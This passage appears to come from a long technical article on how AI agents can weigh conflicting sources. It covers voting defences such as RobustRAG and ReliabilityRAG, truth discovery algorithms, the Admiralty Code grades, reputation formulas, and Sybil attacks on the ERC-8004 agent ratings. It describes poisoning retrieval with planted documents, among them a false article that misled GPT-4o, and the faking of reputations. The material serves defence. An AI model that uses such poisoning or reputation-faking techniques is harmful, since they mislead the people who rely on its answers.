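an answer is safe from b replaced documents if its lead is greater than 2 × b

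This holds even if the attacker knows exactly how the method works. The method guarantees only that the attacker can't change the answer, which may be wrong even without an attack.

Separate answers rarely use the same words, so RobustRAG has two ways to combine them. One collects the keywords from all the answers, keeps those that appear often enough, and has the model write a final answer from them. The other builds the answer one word at a time. For each word, the model reads each document alone and gives every possible next word a probability, and RobustRAG averages these probabilities across the documents. With ten documents, one planted document can change a word's average probability by at most 10 percentage points. If no word has a clear lead, the model chooses the next word without using the documents.

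ReliabilityRAG, which Shen, Imana and colleagues published in 2025, also uses the documents' search ranking. It compares the separate answers to find which ones contradict each other, then looks for the largest group of documents without contradictions, favoring those ranked higher. The model writes its answer from that group. This search takes too long when there are many documents, so the method then draws small samples, with higher-ranked documents more likely to be included, and combines the results. In the researchers' tests, it resisted attacks better than earlier methods and did better on long answers, which RobustRAG handles poorly.

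Preferring higher-ranked results makes sense if the ranking is hard to manipulate. If an attacker's page reaches the top of the results, as the false article did in Shah and Ozgur's test, this preference helps the attacker.

Both methods can tolerate only a limited number of bad documents, so an attacker who publishes the same lie on six sites can outvote four honest sites unless the agent detects the copying. They also have to run the model once per document, and they struggle when the answer has to be pieced together from several documents.

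Voting suits simple factual questions best. For Shah and Ozgur's question about a maximum fine, GPT-4o had read only the false article, but a vote among that article and four of the true ones would have given the right answer. An agent therefore has to collect a fixed number of documents before answering, rather than stopping at the first apparent answer.

### When to return no value

An aggregation rule will produce a number from almost any set of reports, even two that can't both be right. A program therefore needs separate conditions for when to return no value.

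The first condition is having enough live sources. An agent that must tolerate one bad source needs three recent reports, and should refuse to give a value with only two, even if it normally has ten. Chainlink's example from 2020 required at least 14 of 21 nodes to respond before an update. Old reports shouldn't count towards the minimum. In March 2020, heavy traffic on Ethereum kept the lending platform MakerDAO's sources from updating their prices. When the updates arrived, the price jumped, and *SoK* describes sudden, massive liquidations.

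The second condition is the spread between reports. The gap between the highest and lowest of the five quotes at the start of this section is 901% of the median, so a limit on that gap would let one bad source block every update. The distance from the median to the 25th or 75th percentile is only 1%, because the quote of 1,000 doesn't affect it. If the only quotes are $1 and $1,000, the same measure is very large, as it should be.

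Pyth Network's *Best Practices* advises users to consider pausing new activity when the confidence interval is too wide relative to the price. The Sui blockchain's documentation warns that using the midpoint of a wide interval amounts to guessing.

A strict limit on the spread would also reject honest prices. In the turbulent round that Zhai and colleagues found, the highest and lowest honest prices were 13% apart. But the two prices at Synthetix differed by a factor of 1,000, and those at Nostra by even more, so a limit of 50% would have caught both without blocking that round. No limit on the spread would have stopped the attack on Mango, where the exchanges reported the same inflated price.

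When the program refuses to give a price, it should return a result that can't be mistaken for one, so it should not repeat the last good value. Chainlink advises users to pause, or switch to another mode of operation, when a feed misses its scheduled update. Users must also decide which prices are implausible, because most Chainlink feeds no longer use their built-in minimum and maximum.

The same approach works for text. If the number of bad documents that the agent wants to tolerate could overturn the leading answer, the agent should report that the documents disagree and list the competing answers. Ordinary code should make that decision, since most of the models that Schuster and colleagues tested seldom abstained when they should have.

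## Estimating accuracy when the right answer is unknown

A vote or a median gives every source the same influence unless someone supplies weights. The natural weight is a source's accuracy, the share of its reports that are true, but an agent can't calculate that share without knowing the truth. Truth discovery algorithms estimate the sources' accuracy and the true values together. A program can start with a guess about each source's accuracy, use it to estimate the true values, and then use those values to improve the guess.

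Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge-Based Trust*, describe a standard version:

1. Give every source the same starting accuracy, such as 80%.
2. For each fact, calculate the probability of each value from the accuracy of the sources that report it.
3. Set each source's new accuracy to the average probability of the values it reported.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

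Step 2 uses the likelihood ratio from the opening section. Suppose a source has accuracy A, and a question has one true answer and n possible false ones. If a value is true, the source reports it with probability A. If the value is false, the source reports it with probability (1 − A) / n, because its errors are spread over n false values. Each report therefore multiplies a value's score by the ratio of the two:

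multiplier = nA / (1 − A)

### Two rounds by hand

Suppose four business directories, P, Q, R and S, list five companies as active, dormant or dissolved. Each question has two possible false answers, so n = 2. P is always right, Q is right whenever it has an entry, and R and S are each right once, but the program doesn't have this information.

| Company | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | active | active | active | dormant |
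| 2 | active | active | dissolved | active |
| 3 | dormant | dormant | active | dissolved |
| 4 | dissolved | dissolved | active | active |
| 5 | active | no entry | dissolved | dissolved |

A plain vote gets the first three companies right, ties on the fourth and gets the fifth wrong.

In the first round every source has an accuracy of 80%, so each report of a status multiplies that status's score by 2 × 0.8 / 0.2 = 8. For company 1, "active" has three reports and scores 8 × 8 × 8 = 512. "Dormant" has one report and scores 8, while "dissolved" has none and scores 1. Dividing 512 by the total of 521 gives "active" a probability of 98%. For company 5, "dissolved" gets 88% and "active" only 11%.

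P's new accuracy is the average probability of its five values, (98 + 98 + 80 + 50 + 11) / 5 = 67%. Q's is 82%, because it has no entry for company 5, where P's value has a probability of only 11%. R and S both fall to 49%.

In the second round, the multipliers are about 4.1 for P, 8.8 for Q and 1.95 each for R and S. On company 4, "dissolved" now scores 4.1 × 8.8 = 36 and "active" scores 1.95 × 1.95 = 3.8, which breaks the tie. On company 5, P's single report scores 4.1 and the two opposing reports together score 3.8, so P's report narrowly wins.

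| Source | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80% | 67% | 83% | 100% |
| Q | 80% | 82% | 93% | 100% |
| R | 80% | 49% | 31% | 20% |
| S | 80% | 49% | 31% | 20% |

A third round raises the probability that company 5 is active from 46% to 85%. The estimated accuracies of R and S are now below 33%, the score for guessing at random among three answers. Their multipliers are therefore below 1, and a report from either source counts slightly against the value it reports.

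### How much a vote counts

Programs usually add logarithms instead of multiplying, which turns the calculation into a weighted vote:

vote weight = ln(nA / (1 − A))

| Accuracy | Weight on a yes-or-no question (n = 1) | Weight with ten false answers (n = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 2.30 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 2.71 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 4.50 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 6.90 |

When independent sources disagree on a yes-or-no question, an agent can weight each one by the natural log of its odds of being right. A source that is right 90% of the time then has a weight of 2.20, which is more than the combined 2.03 of five sources that are right 60% of the time. Six such sources would outweigh it. A source that is right half the time gets no weight because it is no more accurate than a coin flip.

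With ten possible false answers, just two sources that are each 60% accurate outweigh the one that is 90% accurate, by 5.42 to 4.50. Agreement is stronger evidence when there are more possible false answers, so a program that overlooks copying between sources becomes far too confident.

### Doctors, websites and misread pages

Much of this work builds on a method that the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979 to estimate doctors' error rates from conflicting records on the same patients. Their model gives each observer a separate rate for each kind of mistake, instead of a single accuracy. This matters for rare events. A source that always answers "no" about an event with a 1% probability is 99% accurate but useless, and with separate rates an agent can see that it misses every real event.

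TruthFinder, from 2008, starts from the chance that all the sources supporting a value are wrong. If two independent sources are each 80% accurate, that chance is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so the value starts with a confidence of 96%. It then adjusts the score, for instance by letting similar values support each other, so that a list of two authors adds some support to a list of three that includes both. It also shrinks the scores to allow for sources that aren't independent.

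Such refinements don't reliably beat a plain vote, as Li and colleagues also found. Attia Waguih and Berti-Équille tested 12 algorithms, most of them on the same flight data. The standard method described above got 79% of its answers right and TruthFinder 80%, while a plain vote got 82%. A version of the standard method that also detects copying got 91%. Across five real datasets, they found no clear benefit over voting after accounting for the extra computing time.

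Knowledge-Based Trust, which Dong and colleagues built at Google, deals with a different source of error, the programs that extract facts from web pages. Google used 16 of these extractors to turn pages into simple facts such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA". The extractors introduced far more errors than the pages contained, so a method that attributed every false fact to the page would rate many good websites as untrustworthy.

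In the paper's example, four pages give Obama's nationality as American, two as Kenyan, and two don't mention it. Five extractors read the pages and together produce "USA" 12 times and "Kenya" 12 times, which looks like a tie. The model breaks it in two stages:

1. Decide what each page says. An extractor's output gets a weight of ln(R / Q), where R is the chance that it finds a fact the page states, and Q is the chance that it "finds" one the page doesn't state. The best extractor has a weight of 4.6, and the worst has a weight of 0. An extractor that finds nothing also provides evidence, because a good one would probably have found the fact if it were there.
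2. Decide what is true. Five of the 12 "Kenya" readings turn out to be extraction errors, which leaves four pages against two. If each page is 60% accurate and there are ten possible false answers, "USA" has a probability of 99.5%.

An agent that reads with a language model also needs to distinguish a source's mistakes from the model's. Otherwise, it may lower the source's rating for a mistake that the model made.

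The researchers applied the method to 2.8 billion extracted facts and rated 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites. To check the ratings, they took 100 sites with scores above 0.9 and examined ten facts from each. They judged 85 trustworthy, but only 20 of those 85 had a high PageRank, Google's measure of a page's popularity based on the links to it. A popular site can also be inaccurate. Of 15 gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy.

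Twelve of the 100 sites had earned their scores partly with trivial facts, such as a Hindi film site's statement that its films are in Hindi. A dishonest site could inflate its score by publishing similar facts.

### Using it with language models

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, built a version called RA-RAG for models that answer from retrieved documents. It works as follows:

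1. Write a set of factual questions and have the model answer each one from each source separately.
2. Discard answers that the source's documents don't support, and group answers that mean the same thing.
3. Estimate the true answers and the sources' accuracy in turn, as above, but with a simpler weight: the number of sources times the accuracy, minus 1.
4. For a new question, go down the list from the most reliable source, stop at the first four with relevant information, and take a weighted vote.

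With nine sources, one that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 9 × 0.9 − 1 = 7.1. One that is right 10% of the time gets −0.1, so its votes hardly matter. With 1,000 sources, step 4 cut the model's calls per question from 1,000 to about nine, and accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%.

In the hardest test, seven of the nine sources gave false information 90% of the time. Using Llama 3 8B, RA-RAG answered 55.8% of questions correctly, against 32.7% for a plain vote. Using the sources' true accuracy would have given the same score, so the estimates were good enough for this test. But the simulation picked each unreliable source's false answer independently from nine wrong answers, so these sources seldom agreed, whereas people who spread false information on purpose would have a good reason to coordinate.

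Hwang and colleagues also rated three real sources with GPT-4o-mini and Google News. The method put one politician's accuracy at 17.5%, another's at 53.9% and a social media account's at 66.0%. According to fact-checkers' verdicts and the researchers' own checks, the correct figures were 16.5%, 60.6% and 73.8%. These are good estimates, though Google News may have returned articles about the fact-checks. The politicians' figures cover only claims that fact-checkers chose to examine, so they don't measure how often the politicians tell the truth in general.

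A simpler approach is to show a model all the conflicting values and ask it for the true one. Kucuk, Paton and colleagues (2026) tried this on data about books, films and flights in *Single and Multi Truth Data Fusion using Large Language Models*. They scored the results with F1, which combines the share of the model's answers that are correct with the share of all correct values that it finds.

| Data | Best of four older methods | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
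|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 0.696 | 0.782 | 0.798 |
| Films | 0.796 | 0.817 | 0.804 |
| Flights | 0.821 | 0.912 | 0.336 |

Hiding the flight numbers hardly changed GPT-4o-mini's score, so the score didn't come only from memorised timetables. Some of the model's advantage probably comes from matching times written in different formats, such as "08:00 AM" and "2011-12-01 08:00AM EST", which the older methods treat as a disagreement. Kucuk and colleagues didn't include the method with copy detection that Attia Waguih and Berti-Équille tested, which also scored about 0.91 on flights.

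Claude's flight score is low because it found only 22% of the right values, although 77% of the values it gave were right. The researchers used the prompt that had worked best for GPT-4o-mini and limited replies to 256 tokens, and these choices may explain the low score. In any case, a method that works with one model may fail with another.

### When a majority is wrong together

Suppose R and S in the directory example coordinate and list the same false status for every company. The first four companies are now tied at two against two, and on company 5 R and S lead by two to one because Q has no entry. That lead gives R and S an estimated accuracy of 57% after one round, compared with 50% for Q and 42% for P, which is enough for their answers to win on all five companies in the second round. Further rounds only increase the program's confidence in R and S.

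Something similar happens with real models. In *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, Berti-Equille (2026) gave 160 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark to 13 agents built on five small open models. The six agents that used Llama 3.2 were right 43% to 49% of the time, while the four that used Qwen 2.5 were right 76% to 83%.

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Plain vote | 62.4% |
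| ACCU, the standard method with copy detection | 53.0% |
| TruthFinder | 52.5% |
| Dawid–Skene, with one accuracy per source | 50.0% |

The Dawid–Skene method matched the most common answer among the six Llama agents on 98.8% of questions, and rated these agents as the most reliable even though they were the weakest. Copy detection didn't help much because it depends on finding shared errors, and it misses the largest group's errors when that group's answers are taken as correct.

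The Dawid–Skene algorithm is sound when its assumptions hold. In a simulation with 13 agents that erred independently, it was right 99.2% of the time, compared with 97.8% for a plain vote.

Berti-Equille's remedy is to count all agents built on the same model as roughly one vote, which raised the score on the 160 questions to 71.6%. On 10,000 questions the gain was smaller, from 67.4% to 70.7%. In random selections of the agents, this method beat a plain vote 98% of the time when the largest group of agents sharing a model was less accurate than the rest, but lost 84% of the time when that group was the most accurate. Berti-Equille tried two ways to tell these cases apart without knowing any correct answers, and neither worked.

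A dishonest majority is easier to overcome when its members disagree. Attia Waguih and Berti-Équille simulated collections in which 80% of the sources always lied. When the sources reported only a few different values for each fact, most of the algorithms did worse than guessing. They improved as the number of values grew, because the liars then split their votes. Vote splitting also explains why RA-RAG succeeded when seven of its nine sources were liars.

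### Facts that overlap too little or change

An agent often finds a fact in only one place. The formula then gives the value a probability exactly equal to the source's current accuracy, because the n false answers together score n, and:

(nA / (1 − A)) / (nA / (1 − A) + n) = A

When only one source reports a claim, that claim does not change the agent's estimate of the source's accuracy, however many such claims the source makes. A source could be honest about everything the agent can compare and lie only about what no other source reports.

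A page's accuracy is hard to estimate from only a few facts, and 74% of the pages in Google's collection yielded fewer than five. Grouping small pages from the same website reduced the error in the estimates, but an inaccurate page then gets the same rating as the accurate pages in its group.

Grouping too broadly also hides differences between subjects. A company's website may be reliable about its products but not about its profits. One solution is to rate each source separately on each subject, as one of Kucuk and colleagues' older methods, DART, does. But DART did worse on all three collections than LTM, which doesn't use separate ratings, perhaps because each of DART's ratings rests on less evidence.

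A source's accuracy also changes over time. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that RA-RAG calculates its ratings in advance and would be slow to detect that someone had hacked a reliable account. Recalculating after every new report takes time that an agent may not have. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) notes that truth discovery processes a whole collection at once, whereas a shared memory has to accept or reject each new entry immediately.

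Many questions on which sources disagree don't have a single true answer. In the Google search results that Cattan and colleagues examined, sources differed on 297 of 458 questions. On 115 of them the answers were compatible, such as different dates for different events in Toyota's history, and on another 115 they reflected differing opinions or research findings. Most truth discovery methods would pick one answer and lower the rating of every source that gave another. An agent should therefore check that sources are using the same definitions and dates before it applies such a method.

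### Starting estimates and checked answers

Attia Waguih and Berti-Équille found that the starting accuracy generally makes no difference if it is the same for every source. Unequal starting values can matter a great deal. Suppose R and S in the original directory table start at 95% because they advertise themselves as highly reliable, and P and Q start at 50%. By the third round the program gets all five companies wrong, while a plain vote gets three right. An agent should give sources unequal starting values only if it has evidence for those values.

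The best evidence is facts the agent has checked independently. In the case where R and S coordinate, suppose the agent looks up company 1 in the official register and holds its status fixed as active. P and Q then win the other three tied companies in the second round, and P wins company 5 in the third. One checked fact reverses the result because the contest was nearly even.

Google's researchers did this on a large scale, using facts in Freebase, a public database, to set each source's starting accuracy. Setting the starting accuracies this way cut the average squared error of the main model's probabilities from 0.105 to 0.054. But they also used Freebase to grade the results, so the improvement is probably smaller for facts outside it.

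How the agent uses the checked answers matters. When Berti-Equille fixed the answers to between 1% and 20% of the questions, accuracy on the rest changed by no more than two percentage points, because each answer added only one observation about each agent to the many unchecked ones. Using 20 checked answers to choose the single best agent worked much better. That agent got 80.5% of the MMLU questions right, compared with about 62% for a plain vote and 71% for the method that discounts related agents. Choosing the agent with only five checked answers also beat both methods.

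Twenty answers give only a rough measure of a source's accuracy. If a source is really 80% accurate, its score on 20 random questions will usually fall between about 60% and 95%. A sample this size is enough to distinguish it from a source that is right 45% of the time, but not from one that is right 75% of the time.

If the agent only needs to know which of two groups of sources to believe, it should check facts they disagree on, since checking facts they agree on can't show which group is right. To estimate a source's overall accuracy, it should check a random sample of facts, because disputed facts tend to be harder and checking only those would make most sources look less accurate than they are.

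## Grading sources and keeping a record of them

An agent that will use a source again should record what it learns about that source. The record can include estimates made without known outcomes, like those in the previous section, and every answer the agent has checked itself. The result is a reputation, a stored judgment of the source. Intelligence services have kept such judgments for decades, and NATO still uses the two-character grades that the British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division devised during the Second World War.

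### Two grades for every report

*FM 2-22.3* (2006), the US Army's manual for soldiers who question informants and prisoners, defines the Admiralty Code's letters for sources and numbers for reports roughly as follows:

| Source | | Report | |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reliable: no doubts, always right so far | 1 | Confirmed by other independent sources |
| B | Usually reliable: minor doubts, right most of the time | 2 | Probably true: unconfirmed, but logical and consistent with other information |
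| C | Fairly reliable: doubts, but has been right before | 3 | Possibly true: reasonably logical, agrees with some other information |
| D | Not usually reliable: significant doubts, but has been right before | 4 | Doubtfully true: possible but not logical, no other information |
| E | Unreliable: a history of wrong information | 5 | Improbable: not logical, contradicted by other information |
| F | Cannot be judged: no history | 6 | Cannot be judged: no basis for an evaluation |

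The letter grade depends on the source's earlier reports, and the number grade depends on whether this report makes sense and fits the other evidence. Separate grades make an analyst less likely to reject a true report just because it came from a known liar.

The two grades are most useful when they conflict. An A5 report comes from an excellent source but contradicts everything else. The false bitcoin price at Ostium, which carried a genuine signature, was an A5. If the grades are accurate, A5s should be rare, and one probably means that something has changed. Someone may have taken over the source, the agent may have misread the message, or the source may be the first to report a real event. An agent should find out which before it acts.

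A grade of E1 means that the source is unreliable but independent sources confirm its report. The agent can use the fact, but the case for it would be about as strong without the unreliable source. A forged document that reached an analyst by three routes could also earn a 1 if the analyst mistook the routes for independent sources.

F and 6 both mean "cannot be judged". According to the manual, an F doesn't necessarily mean the source can't be trusted, only that it has no history to judge by, and a 6 usually means the information is completely new. An agent searching the web often encounters F sources. It should avoid relying on an E source, but it should find out more about an F source, perhaps by asking it something the agent can already check. A program that has to give every source a score loses this distinction between unreliable and unknown sources.

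The definitions are loose in places. The only difference between C and D is "doubt" versus "significant doubt", and an odd claim on a new subject could be a 4 or a 6. One letter also covers authenticity, honesty and competence. An agent would do better to grade these separately, because a signature can establish authenticity, and a careless source needs a different response from a dishonest one.

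The code would not have caught the US energy secretary's post on the tanker escort, which an analyst would probably have graded A2 or B2.

### How officers used the grades

*Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) describes a US Army field exercise whose results were published in 1968. Fewer than half the reports had grades. Of those that did, 87% had matching reliability and accuracy ratings (A1, B2, C3, D4, E5 or F6). B2 alone made up 74%, so someone could have guessed most of the grades without reading the reports.

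Some of this is expected, because good sources mostly give credible reports. It is harder to explain why three quarters of the grades were B2. Part of the reason may be that B2 is a comfortable grade to give, since it lets the grader approve of a report without vouching for it. In a follow-up, officers on an intelligence course disagreed with the school's answer about one time in seven for the source and half the time for the report. A flow chart meant to guide them made no difference.

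Samet then tested 37 Army captains who had nearly finished their intelligence training. In one task, they saw one of the two grades and estimated the probability of each possible value of the other. Ten treated the scales as independent and gave each value a probability of one in six. The other 27 expected the grades to match, so that a C source would most often come with a 3.

Samet took this as evidence against the Army's rule that officers should judge the two scales independently. But an officer can judge the source and the report on separate evidence and still expect the grades to be correlated, just as height and weight are correlated even though a doctor measures them separately. When asked directly, 24 of the 37 captains said they could not truly make the two judgments independently, which is stronger evidence against the rule.

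The captains also disagreed about what the grades meant. Asked for the probability that a report was true if its source was "fairly reliable", they gave answers from 40% to 80%. One put "not usually reliable" as high as 70%. They agreed much better on the order, and their rankings of the 25 combinations from A1 to E5 had an average correlation of .89. The grades are therefore good enough for deciding which of two reports to believe, but not for a calculation that needs a probability. (These were also the more consistent officers, because Samet had already excluded 12 of the 49 who attended both sessions for incoherent answers.)

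On average, the captains gave an A1 report a 96% chance of being true, an E1 report 75%, an A5 report 38% and an E5 report 14%. One step down in the report's grade lowered the probability by about 15 points, and one step down in the source's grade by about 7. So they gave the report's grade about twice the weight of the source's.

More recent results differ. When 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts rated combinations of grades from 0 to 100, they gave the two grades roughly equal weight in most of their answers. They rated E1 as slightly more accurate than A5. But when asked how trustworthy the information was, they rated A5 above E1 and also favoured the better source in the other two comparisons. Because a small change in the question reversed the order, an agent that passes on a "trust score" should state what the score measures.

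Another 175 people from Canada and the United States, mostly unfamiliar with the code, answered in much the same way, which suggests that the analysts' training made little difference. Only 62% of the analysts said they knew the scales. Both groups gave some of their ratings twice. An earlier study had found answers less stable when the two grades conflicted, but this pattern disappeared with a different measure of error. Answers were most stable for moderate mismatches such as A3. Participants in these experiments saw only the grades, without a report, so the results may not apply to real cases.

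### One probability or two grades

Samet proposed replacing both grades with a single probability that the report is true, based on everything the analyst knows, including the source's record. A probability of 70% means the same thing to everyone who understands probability, and a program can calculate with it. Twenty-one of the 37 captains also favoured a single scale.

A single number doesn't show which grade produced it. For example, the captains' average for A5 is 38%, between their averages for C4 and D4. An agent can ignore a C4, which is an ordinary rumour, but an A5 may be the first sign that someone has stolen a trusted source's key.

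A single number can also lead to double counting. Suppose an event has a 10% probability, and a source reports that it happened. The source is nine times more likely to make this report if the event happened than if it didn't, so the odds rise from 1:9 to 9:9, or 50%. One agent passes this 50% to another and mentions the source. The second agent also knows the source is good, so it multiplies the odds by nine again and arrives at 90%, counting the same report twice.

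Samet also wanted to keep a separate, regularly updated record of each source, perhaps divided by subject, which makes his proposal less radical than it first looks. The record would help decide which sources to use, and would serve as the best estimate of a report's accuracy when there was no other evidence. An agent hardly has to choose between a source record and a probability, because it can store the source's record, the evidence for and against the report, and the probability calculated from them, and send all three to any other agent that needs the result. I would add the Admiralty Code's two "cannot be judged" values, which a probability alone cannot express.

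### Turning a record into a number

A common way to calculate a reputation is the beta formula, which Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail proposed for online markets in 2002:

score = (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2)

"Good" and "bad" are the numbers of true and false reports so far. The extra 1 and 2 give a new source a score of .50 and keep a short record from producing an extreme score. A source with three true reports and no false ones gets 4/5, or .80, rather than 1.

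The score doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. A new source has .50, and so does a source with 50 true reports and 50 false ones. The agent knows the second source's accuracy fairly well, at somewhere between 40% and 60%, and knows nothing about the first. One remedy is to calculate a cautious estimate as well, a level that the source's accuracy exceeds with 95% probability:

| True reports, none false | Score | Cautious estimate |
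|---|---|---|
| 0 | .50 | .05 |
| 3 | .80 | .47 |
| 20 | .95 | .87 |
| 98 | .99 | .97 |

It takes about 300 true reports in a row to raise the cautious estimate to .99. The agent should count only reports it has checked. If it counts every report that nobody complained about, a source can build a good score by making claims that are hard to check.

The more serious weakness is that every report counts the same. A source with 98 true reports has a score of .99. If its next report is a lie that makes the agent lose everything it has, the score only falls to 99/101, or .98.

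Weighting by the value at stake corrects this. Suppose each of the 98 true reports supported a payment of $10, and the lie supported one of $50,000. If every $10 counts as one report, the lie counts as 5,000 reports, and the score falls to 99/5,100, or about .02.

Weighting by value gives the source a fair score, but only after the money is gone. To be warned beforehand, the agent can keep separate scores for small and large payments. The source then scores .99 for payments of around $10 but has no record for payments of $50,000, which is graded F. Value weighting can also be gamed, because two accounts with the same owner can pay each other $50,000 back and forth all day, losing only the transaction fees, and report each time that all went well.

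Sources also change, so old reports should count for less. One simple method is to multiply the old counts by 0.9 whenever a new report comes in. After a long run of true reports, the "good" count settles at 10 and the score at 11/12, or .92. One lie then lowers the score to .83, a much bigger drop than the one from .99 to .98 without discounting. But the score also recovers quickly, and 20 more true reports bring it back to .91. To slow the recovery, the agent can make the bad count fade more slowly than the good one, though honest mistakes then also stay on the record for longer.

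If the agent keeps a separate score for each subject, as Samet suggested, each score is based on little evidence. As a compromise, the agent can start each subject with the source's overall score, weighted as if it were a few reports. Suppose a source is right 90% of the time overall, and the agent counts this as four reports, 3.6 good and 0.4 bad. On company profits, the source has been right once and wrong twice. Its score for profits is then (3.6 + 1) / (4 + 3), or 0.66. The beta formula would give 0.40 from those three reports alone. As more reports about profits come in, the overall score matters less.

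With all these scores, a source that an agent wrongly marks as bad early on may never recover, because the agent mostly learns whether a report was right by acting on it. Checking a few of the ignored reports from time to time would correct this.

### Using other people's ratings

An agent has no first-hand experience of most sources, but it can ask others who may. However, one person can pose as many raters, which is called a Sybil attack. The computer scientist John Douceur introduced the term in 2002. If the agent averages all the ratings it finds, whoever creates the most accounts can control the result.

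EigenTrust, which Sepandar Kamvar, Mario Schlosser and Hector Garcia-Molina published in 2003, gives more weight to raters who are themselves trusted. They designed it for file-sharing networks, where strangers offered one another files and many of the files were fake. It works as follows:

1. Each participant divides 100% of its trust among the others, in proportion to its good dealings with each one minus its bad ones. A negative result counts as zero.
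2. A few participants known to be honest receive all the trust at the start.
3. In each round, everyone passes on their trust according to their own division, except for a fixed part, which goes back to the starting group.
4. The rounds continue until the numbers settle.

Suppose an agent puts only itself in the starting group, and 20% of all trust returns to it in each round. Based on its own experience, it gives 75% of its trust to source B and 25% to source C, and B and C trust only each other. Two fake accounts, X and Y, also trust only each other. The trust settles at 20% for the agent, 42% for B, 38% for C and nothing for X and Y, because the agent, B and C give X and Y no trust.

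Now suppose X deceives C into giving it 10% of C's trust. X and Y end up with 13% of the total between them, which is more than C meant to give, because they keep passing the trust back and forth. With 2,000 fake accounts instead of two, the attacker would still hold 13%. The group's share depends on how much trust honest participants give it, and the attacker has to earn or steal that trust. *AgentValve* (2026), a proposal for authorising payments between AI agents, also relies on the principle that new fake identities can't increase the amount that honest agents extend to them as a group.

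EigenTrust has three drawbacks for an agent judging data. Its scores are shares of a total, so B's 42% is not the probability that B's next report is true, and the agent can't use it in Bayes' rule. It assumes that a good supplier is also a good judge of other suppliers, which may be false. And because negative results count as zero, a participant that has cheated C ten times looks the same to C as one it has never met, so EigenTrust can't distinguish the Admiralty Code's E (unreliable) from its F (reliability cannot be judged).

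### Public ratings for AI agents

ERC-8004, a standard that provides a public reputation system for AI agents, went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. It has separate registries for identities, ratings and independent checks of an agent's work. An agent that needs a data supplier could look up the candidates' ratings before it pays any of them. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected every registration and rating up to 13 May on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains.

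They found 173,473 registered agents, but most were placeholders. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB and 15% on Base had a valid description that listed at least one service. The ratings were worse:

| | Ethereum | BNB | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once those are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
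| Median cost of faking or ruining a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The flags are inferred from coordinated behaviour and don't prove that one person owned the accounts. Some of the accounts may belong to platforms that rate agents automatically. But in either case, an agent would be wrong to count their ratings as separate opinions.

The rules forbid owners to rate their own agents, but an owner can do so from a second account. A reviewer doesn't need to have used the agent or put down any money. *AgentValve* cites the finding that more than 98% of the ratings on each blockchain include neither a declared proof of payment nor a link to a task.

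The ratings also have no common scale, so an agent that averages them all gets a meaningless number. Under the label "review", some people on Ethereum scored out of 5 and others out of 100, so a perfect 5 can look like a terrible score out of 100. Another label on Base contains revenue figures in the thousands. Xiong and colleagues explain that the designers deliberately left the rating field open so it could hold anything from response times to profits.

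The registry's own summary function takes a mean, and a single rating can move a mean anywhere if its size is practically unlimited. For an agent with n ratings, the attacker needs to submit:

rating = (n + 1) × target average − n × current average

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero. Limiting each rating to between 0 and 100 or using the median would prevent this, but neither would help the typical agent much. Rated agents on Ethereum have two ratings on average, so two or three fake ones are enough to outvote the real ones.

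The standard's designers knew about the Sybil problem and warned in the specification against counting all ratings. The summary function requires users to list the reviewers to include. Users have to work out which reviewers are honest, and Xiong and colleagues found that the services expected to rate the reviewers did not exist yet. The registry for independent checks, which might have provided better evidence, was not in use on any of the three blockchains. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) reports that nobody withdrew a rating in the period it covers, so errors probably stayed in the record.

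The data covers only the first three and a half months, and the registries may improve. Given their state in May, an agent would have been right to grade nearly every candidate F, including those with an average rating of 100. It could still have used the few ratings that came with proof of payment, starting with those from reviewers it had dealt with itself. Such proof is weaker than it looks, because owners can pay themselves. Requiring reviewers to put down a deposit they could lose would be one way to make fake accounts more expensive.

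### New names and second-hand names

A reputation only restrains a source that wants to keep its name. Under the beta formula, a new source scores .50, so any source with a lower score gains by starting again under another name. Harsher penalties increase that gain. The source that fell to .02 after its $50,000 lie can get back to .50 by opening a new account.

Starting every source with almost no trust removes the temptation to replace a bad name with a new one, but it puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage because of the dishonest ones. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick described this in 2001 as the social cost of cheap pseudonyms. The disadvantage is smaller if the agent treats a new source as an F and tries it out on questions where an error would do little harm. It is also smaller when names are hard to replace, as with a company that has filed accounts under one registration number for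 20 years.

A source can also take on another source's reputation. The *Ashland Daily Tidings*, an Oregon newspaper founded in the 19th century, closed in 2023. The next year, Oregon Public Broadcasting reported that a website using the newspaper's name was publishing articles, apparently produced with the help of AI, under the names of real journalists who had not written them. A program that rated the site by its address would have given the new articles the old newspaper's rating.

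ERC-8004 makes such transfers easy, because each identity is a token that its owner can sell. When an identity is transferred, the registry clears the payment address but keeps the ratings, which it files under the identity's number. A transfer isn't suspicious in itself. One platform on Base registered 6,975 identities and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses, presumably those of its users. An agent should still treat a change of owner, signing key or web host as the start of a new record, and keep the old one only as background.

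### Sources that are honest until it pays to lie

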